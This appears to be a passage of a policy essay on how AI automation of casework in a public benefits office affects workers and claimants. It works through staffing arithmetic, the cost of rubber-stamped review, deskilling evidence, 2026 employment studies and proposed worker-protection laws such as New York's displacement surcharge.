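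The productivity effect works differently in a benefits office. A shop that cuts its prices sells more, but halving the cost of a decision does not make more people eligible for housing benefit. Any extra demand for workers must come from what the government does with the savings, such as paying for home visits or cutting taxes. New tasks help workers only as long as people do them better than AI, and AI systems now learn many office tasks quickly.

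Acemoglu and Restrepo are most critical of what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but barely cheaper or better. Workers lose the tasks, and productivity rises too little to create much demand for their labor elsewhere. Automated customer service is a common example.

Automating a public service can even waste more time than it saves. Suppose a chatbot answers 50,000 calls a year that would each have taken an operator five minutes, which saves the office about 4,200 hours. If one caller in five gets a useless answer and spends half an hour sorting it out, callers lose 5,000 hours. The office would report a saving, even though it and its callers together had lost about 800 hours. Robodebt similarly moved work to claimants.

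### Imitating workers and their bargaining power

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers lose bargaining power when AI imitates what they do, because their employers need them less. If AI instead does things that people cannot do, workers remain necessary and can insist on a share of what they and the AI produce together. He worries about politics as well as pay, since people whose labour nobody needs come to depend on whoever controls the machines. He also thinks technologists, businesses and policymakers all have too strong an incentive to choose imitation.

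In *Will AI take everyone's job?*, an October 2026 article for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Rougeot similarly argues that the effect on jobs is not predetermined, because it depends on millions of separate decisions to use AI. Each decision may be sensible for the firm or employee who makes it, even if together they put many people out of work. She sees this as a coordination problem of the kind governments exist to solve.

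Both arguments are persuasive about private firms but need some adjustment for a benefits office. An office cannot always choose augmentation instead of replacement, because a system that lets one caseworker do the work of three augments her and makes two colleagues unnecessary. When public employees gain bargaining power, the money they win comes from taxpayers or other services, not from a company's profits, so giving them more power does not automatically improve the general welfare.

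Keeping people in the work can, however, be a check on an agency. Staff whom the agency needs can refuse to approve debts they think are unlawful, or at least make their objections awkward to ignore. An agency that can run without them has removed people who might have objected.

### The case for the people who use the service

The Manhattan Institute states the opposing view: "Government exists to serve citizens, not to maximize public employment." If a program can do the same work as accurately for less, people get an answer sooner and the government can spend the savings elsewhere. Many claimants are poorer than the caseworkers, so keeping a service expensive to protect jobs can take from people who have less.

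Defenders of the labour principle can answer that the gains are spread thinly while the losses fall on a few people and last for years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan showed in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Pennsylvania earned about 25% less per year over the long term than they otherwise would have. Their employers were in distress and many of the jobs were in declining industries, so a caseworker today might do better. Still, a month's severance pay would cover only a small part of a loss that size.

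This is a good reason to compensate or rehire displaced workers, but it does not show that people should keep doing the tasks. The size of the savings matters because an office that saves enough could protect its workers and still improve the service.

### An office with 100,000 claims

Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year and each takes a caseworker 1.5 hours. If AI prepares the decisions, a careful review takes half an hour per claim and rubber-stamping takes three minutes. A full-time caseworker works 1,600 hours a year after holidays and costs the office $40 an hour.

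| | Hours per claim | Hours a year | Full-time posts | Hours freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5 | 150,000 | 94 | – |
| AI with careful review | 0.5 | 50,000 | 31 | 100,000 |
| AI with rubber-stamping | 0.05 | 5,000 | 3 | 145,000 |

With careful review, the office could use the 100,000 hours to cut about 62 posts and save $4 million a year, before paying for the software. If the 62 caseworkers each earned $50,000 and lost a quarter of it, as in Pennsylvania, their combined loss would be $775,000 a year. The office could cover this with less than a fifth of its savings, but nothing obliges it to, and caseworkers who are not compensated still bear the loss.

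It could instead use the hours to decide claims faster. If 25,000 claims are waiting, a new applicant waits about three months. Clearing them takes 12,500 hours, and if all the staff stayed, they could finish in under seven weeks while keeping up with new claims. This is probably the most popular use of the hours, but it needs only an eighth of the hours saved in one year, so it cannot justify keeping 94 caseworkers permanently.

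Difficult cases need far more time. If one claim in ten is difficult, the office could spend three extra hours on each, enough to phone an employer or visit someone who cannot fill in the form. That would take 30,000 hours a year. Once the queue had gone, the office would still free 70,000 hours a year and would need 50 caseworkers instead of 94.

Under any of these plans, time spent on review reduces the staff hours saved. Each extra minute of review per claim takes 1,667 hours a year, or about one post. A finance director could therefore cut about ten more posts by reducing review from thirty minutes to twenty, and the procedure manual would still describe a human in the loop.

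### What the cheaper review costs

Rubber-stamping frees another 45,000 hours, worth $1.8 million or 28 posts. Suppose the program is wrong on 5% of claims. Careful reviewers correct 60% of its 5,000 errors and wrongly change 1% of its sound recommendations, which leaves 2,950 wrong decisions. Reviewers who rubber-stamp correct 5% of the errors and change nothing else, which leaves 4,750. Careful review therefore prevents 1,800 wrong decisions, and preventing each one takes 25 more hours of staff time, worth $1,000.

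The office would recover little of that money through fewer appeals. If half of the 1,800 people appealed and each appeal took four hours, preventing the errors would save it only 3,600 hours. An office that counts only its own costs therefore has good reason to rubber-stamp. But a family wrongly refused help with its rent may lose several thousand dollars in a year, and some families will lose their home. Careful review is cheap compared with these losses, provided it catches errors at something like this rate. If reviewers caught only 25% of the errors, they would leave 4,700 wrong decisions, barely fewer than rubber-stamping would, and the $1.8 million would be better spent on fixing the program.

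A duty to review carefully also protects jobs, because it keeps 28 posts that rubber-stamping would remove. It does nothing for the other 62.

### What assistants do to output and skills

The hours in this example are invented, but experiments have measured how much AI can help with similar work. According to the Manhattan Institute, the customer-support study that found the 14% productivity gain covered more than 5,000 agents, and novices gained most. The institute also cites a randomised experiment in which generative AI cut the time professionals spent on routine writing by about 40% and improved the quality of that writing. Both studies predate much more capable models, so they may understate what an office could save now. But they measured people working with an AI assistant, so an office cannot assume the same quality if it removes the people.

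The large gains for novices are good for a public service, because new caseworkers may become competent sooner. They are less clearly good for experienced staff. If a tool gives a newcomer much of what a colleague learned in ten years, the colleague's experience is worth less in a pay negotiation, even though the tool has made everyone more capable.

Firms have been slower to see gains than these experiments might suggest. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 31% of French firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. A gain on one task may also be offset by extra work elsewhere, such as checking the output.

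People who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study did not use random assignment, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the fall.

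A similar decline would be a serious problem for the benefits office, which relies on caseworkers who can judge claims themselves to catch bad recommendations. To keep its staff in practice, as the housing office could, it might have them decide 5% of claims without AI. That would take an extra 5,000 hours a year, or about three posts.

### The employment evidence in 2026

So far, AI seems to have affected who gets hired more than who gets dismissed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They found no economy-wide job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% overall.

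Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs.

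Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared replacement with augmentation. They used data on requests to Anthropic's model Claude, classified by whether the model takes over a task or helps someone do it. Young people's employment fell mostly in occupations where the model takes over tasks, and was flat or rising where it helps. This fits the argument of *The Turing Trap*, although requests to one company's model are an indirect measure of what employers do.

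The study does not prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The evidence is therefore least reliable for the public services where the labour principle has advanced the most.

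Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the paper flawed. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. The Stanford gap, however, remains after controlling for remote work. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home on a computer are often jobs that AI can do too.

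The French results show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall in hiring may come from lower turnover rather than lost jobs.

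An earlier French study is more discouraging for office staff. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that firms' employment and sales grew after they adopted AI, as the productivity effect predicts. But employment fell where firms used AI for administrative processes, which make up much of a benefits office's work.

Canada shows the least sign that AI has affected employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), compared occupations from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that employment grew at similar rates whether or not AI could easily replace the work. Employment grew more slowly for people under 30 (about 5%) than for those aged 30 to 49 (about 10%), but young people's jobs did no worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others.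 A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

These averages could hide an effect that is still small. About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, and 6% of those, or less than 1% of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of it. Mehdi and Frenette also caution that their measure of exposure reflects experts' views of what AI could do, and that immigration and trade tensions affected the same years. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get work.

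### Protecting workers without freezing tasks

A ban on transferring duties would stop the office from using the system as described, so nobody would get the 100,000 hours. Other policies allow the transfer and are meant to control what happens to the workers.

**Bargaining before introduction**, which a pending New York bill would require of public employers, best fits the arithmetic because management and the union can divide the hours between reviews, difficult cases and jobs. Its weakness is that claimants take no part in the bargaining. Management and the union could agree to shorten reviews and split the savings between the budget and a pay rise, and neither would lose by it. Publishing the agreed minutes per claim would at least let claimants' groups object.

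Advance notice costs little and gives people time to look for work, but Canada's experience suggests that time alone may not be enough. New York legislators have proposed making employers disclose whether AI or automation caused a layoff, much as California's SB 951 does for mass layoffs.

**Retraining** has a mixed record. Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes in *What Works?* (2018) and found effects close to zero in the short run but better results after two or three years, particularly for programmes that built skills. Workers need an income in the meantime. A New Jersey bill described in MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefit and create an account for transition programmes. The extra benefit would help, but 26 weeks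 is short compared with the time training takes to show results. The bill would also leave someone who lost the same job to a budget cut with less support, which is hard to justify.

Reassignment protects current employees most reliably. If the office needs 50 caseworkers instead of 94 and 8% leave each year, it can get there in seven to eight years without dismissing anyone, as long as it gives surplus staff other work in the meantime. But it would hire nobody during that time, instead of the usual seven or so people a year. Hiring falls in the same way in the American and French data, and a promise of "no redundancies" makes this more likely. An agreement could reserve three or four trainee posts a year and accept a slower reduction. The office will need these trainees anyway to replace experienced reviewers when they retire.

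### A surcharge on displacement

The New York State Senate's proposed *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025) would impose a surcharge of 2% of business income on private-sector corporations that dismiss enough employees, or substantially cut their hours, because of automation. The threshold is 25 employees for a firm with 100 to 250 staff and rises in steps to 250 for a firm with more than 1,000. An earlier version, described on the New York State Senate website, set it at 15 workers. The money would go to retraining and workforce programmes or to the unemployment insurance fund.

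Employers with more than 100 staff would also have to assess each AI system before using it and at least every two years after that, and estimate how many employees it had displaced or would displace. They would send the assessment to the state labour department 30 days before introducing the system. The estimates would be useful to the department even without a surcharge, and more useful to a union, but the bill does not require employers to give unions a copy.

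The surcharge is sound in principle, since a firm that gains from automation would help pay for its effects on others, but the formula is poor. A company with 1,200 employees and business income of $50 million would owe nothing if it replaced 249 people. If it replaced 250, it would owe $1 million, or $4,000 for each of them, and it could then replace another 250 at no further charge. A company making a loss would owe nothing however many people it replaced. The bill also does not specify the period over which to count the dismissals.

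Proving that AI caused a redundancy would also be difficult. DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons, perhaps because it sounds better than falling sales. A surcharge would reverse that incentive, and firms would blame falling sales for redundancies that AI had caused. Some firms could also apply for a waiver, including farms that need automation and businesses with a labour shortage. Firms that had displaced nobody could still face a separate 2% surcharge on corporations that use AI for "data mining", which the bill defines broadly enough to include ordinary database searches.

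Both houses sent the bill to their labour committees, and it will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. Even an improved version would miss most of what the American and French studies describe, because the bill counts dismissals and reduced hours but not the young people a firm never hires. A charge based on the fall in a firm's total payroll would reflect those missing hires, but it would also penalise firms whose payroll fell because they lost customers.

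The surcharge would not apply to the benefits office either, since a public agency has no business income to tax. For public bodies, the budget is a more direct tool. A finance ministry could let the office keep the funding for some of the hours it frees, on condition that it spends them on review, difficult cases and trainees. The ministry could take back the money if the time stamps show that reviews have shrunk to three minutes.
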